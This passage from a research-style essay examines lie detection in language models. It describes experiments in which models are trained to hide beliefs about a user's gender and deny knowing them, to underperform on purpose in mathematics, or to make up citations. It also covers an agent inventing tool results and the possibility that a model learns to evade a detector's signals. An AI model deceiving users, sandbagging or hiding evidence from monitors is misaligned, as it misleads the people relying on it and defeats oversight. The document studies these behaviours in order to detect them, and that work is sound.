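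The closest training experiment, *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. According to a summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model also came to dislike having its reasoning monitored and to want lasting memory, although the training data mentioned neither. It remained cooperative on practical tasks. Training a model to say something about itself can therefore affect its other stated preferences, but this experiment did not train the model to deny being conscious or find that it had become dishonest. *Consciousness Cluster* also found that Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 express uncertainty about whether they are conscious. A developer who does not want a model to claim consciousness can aim for that answer, which is honest if the model really is uncertain.

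### How well do lie detectors work?

A developer who suspects that a model is lying can compare its statement with a probe's reading of what it believes, but a mismatch does not always mean the model is lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a probe and a model's output disagreed about whether a statement was true, which some researchers had taken as a sign of lying. Often the probe was better at expressing uncertainty when the model did not know the answer. In other cases, the probe was more accurate on some questions and the output on others.

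Researchers need examples of lies to test a lie detector, and they can't identify a lie without knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to say it as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

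The researchers trained 13 models of their own. Some secretly believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, these models used the feminine form of the verb and explained why in their written reasoning. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, they reasoned that they knew but should deny knowing, and then said that they had no information. Other models secretly underperformed on mathematics questions or made up academic citations.

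The researchers checked that the beliefs went beyond the training examples by setting new tasks that depended indirectly on those beliefs. In 78% of these tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the gender they had learned, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. The models that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

They then compared three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities. The first was a probe trained on honest and deceptive statements. For the second, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read its activations as it answered. For the third, they asked it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for patterns in the answers that are typical after a lie. Each score is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

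| Detector | Models told to lie in the prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All the detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. On models that had learned to lie in training, only the follow-up question was still useful for detecting lies. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

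The advantage comes from a circularity in testing lie detectors that is hard to escape. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting its lie, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that they can expose by some other means. This leaves out the lies that nobody can expose. Smith and colleagues make the related point that if researchers use a model's written reasoning to decide which answers are deceptive, they will label as honest every deception that the model does not write down.

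Even a fairly accurate lie detector may not justify confidence about a single answer. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are lies, and that a detector catches 65% of the lies and clears 65% of the honest answers. It flags about 33 lies and 333 honest answers, so only 9% of the flagged answers are lies. If both rates rise to 91%, the best score that Cooney and colleagues got from a detector of this kind on GLM 5.1, a large open model, 35% of the flagged answers are lies. These flags may be useful for deciding which answers to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a particular model of lying.

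These results seem to conflict with those from the censored models, which could judge their own falsehoods very well. The subject of the lies may explain the difference. The censored models made false claims about history, and their training had not taught them to misjudge such claims when they were presented as someone else's. Cooney's models lied about themselves, and their training covered direct questions about the lie. A hiring model's claim that "both groups do equally well" resembles the censored models' claims, while a claim that "group membership played no part in my decision" is closer to those of Cooney's models and so probably harder to catch.

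How well a probe detects a lie also depends on the kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that truth probes trained on one subject usually work on others but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training a probe on all the kinds of statement together restored its performance. A probe for the hiring model should therefore be trained on data that includes examples of flattery and agreement, because an employer may make it obvious which answer they want.

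Detection looks more promising when the model has to act over many steps. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete because a tool or file was missing. Sometimes it reported the problem, and sometimes it invented a result. Their detector used activations from before the decisive step, and ranked a random deceptive run above a random honest one about 90% of the time, even without the last seven steps before the decisive one. At the start of a task, it did no better than guessing. Pushing the activations towards honesty turned 56% of a selected set of deceptive runs into honest ones. But they trained the detector on runs whose dishonesty was visible in the record, and tested it on one model and five types of task. It can predict fabrication in situations like these, but has not been shown to read the model's beliefs in general.

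### When there is no gap to find

All these detectors check for signs that a model is saying something it does not believe. A developer who changes the belief itself removes those signs. If the hiring model has come to believe that both groups do equally well, it can say so sincerely, and a perfect lie detector should clear the statement. This is a good outcome if the statement is true, but if it is false, the model misinforms the employer while passing every test of honesty.

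In the medical example, a model successfully trained to believe a falsely low rate for group B would sincerely understate the risk. Doctors who relied on it would miss cases, and an auditor might find no trace of the correct rate in the model. If the developer had only trained the model to deny the difference, it might still use the correct rate in its calculations, and an auditor might be able to recover that rate, as Casademunt and colleagues recovered censored facts.

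Doubts about where a claim comes from do not protect a model well against such changes. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of synthetic documents made little difference to whether a model believed them. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. The falsehoods that their stricter probe did not detect were among the most plausible, and so among those users would be least likely to question.

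A change of belief may be incomplete, so that a model states the new claim in conversation but falls back on the old one in a calculation. Sutradhar and Roger found that models are especially likely to abandon beliefs that come from the prompt. A detector could find the conflict between the two claims, but it would not show which one was true.

Using a lie detector during training carries a further risk. Suppose a developer penalises the hiring model whenever it says that the groups do equally well and the detector flags the statement. The model could respond by reporting its real estimate, by hiding the signs that the detector uses, or by coming to believe the statement. In all three cases, the detector would stop flagging what the model says. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models against their detectors, so their results do not show which response is most likely.

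To catch a sincere falsehood, someone has to compare the model's claims with evidence from outside the model. For the hiring model, that means checking its estimates against how recruits from each group actually perform. Developers could also help by disclosing which beliefs they deliberately changed, so that auditors know which claims to check.
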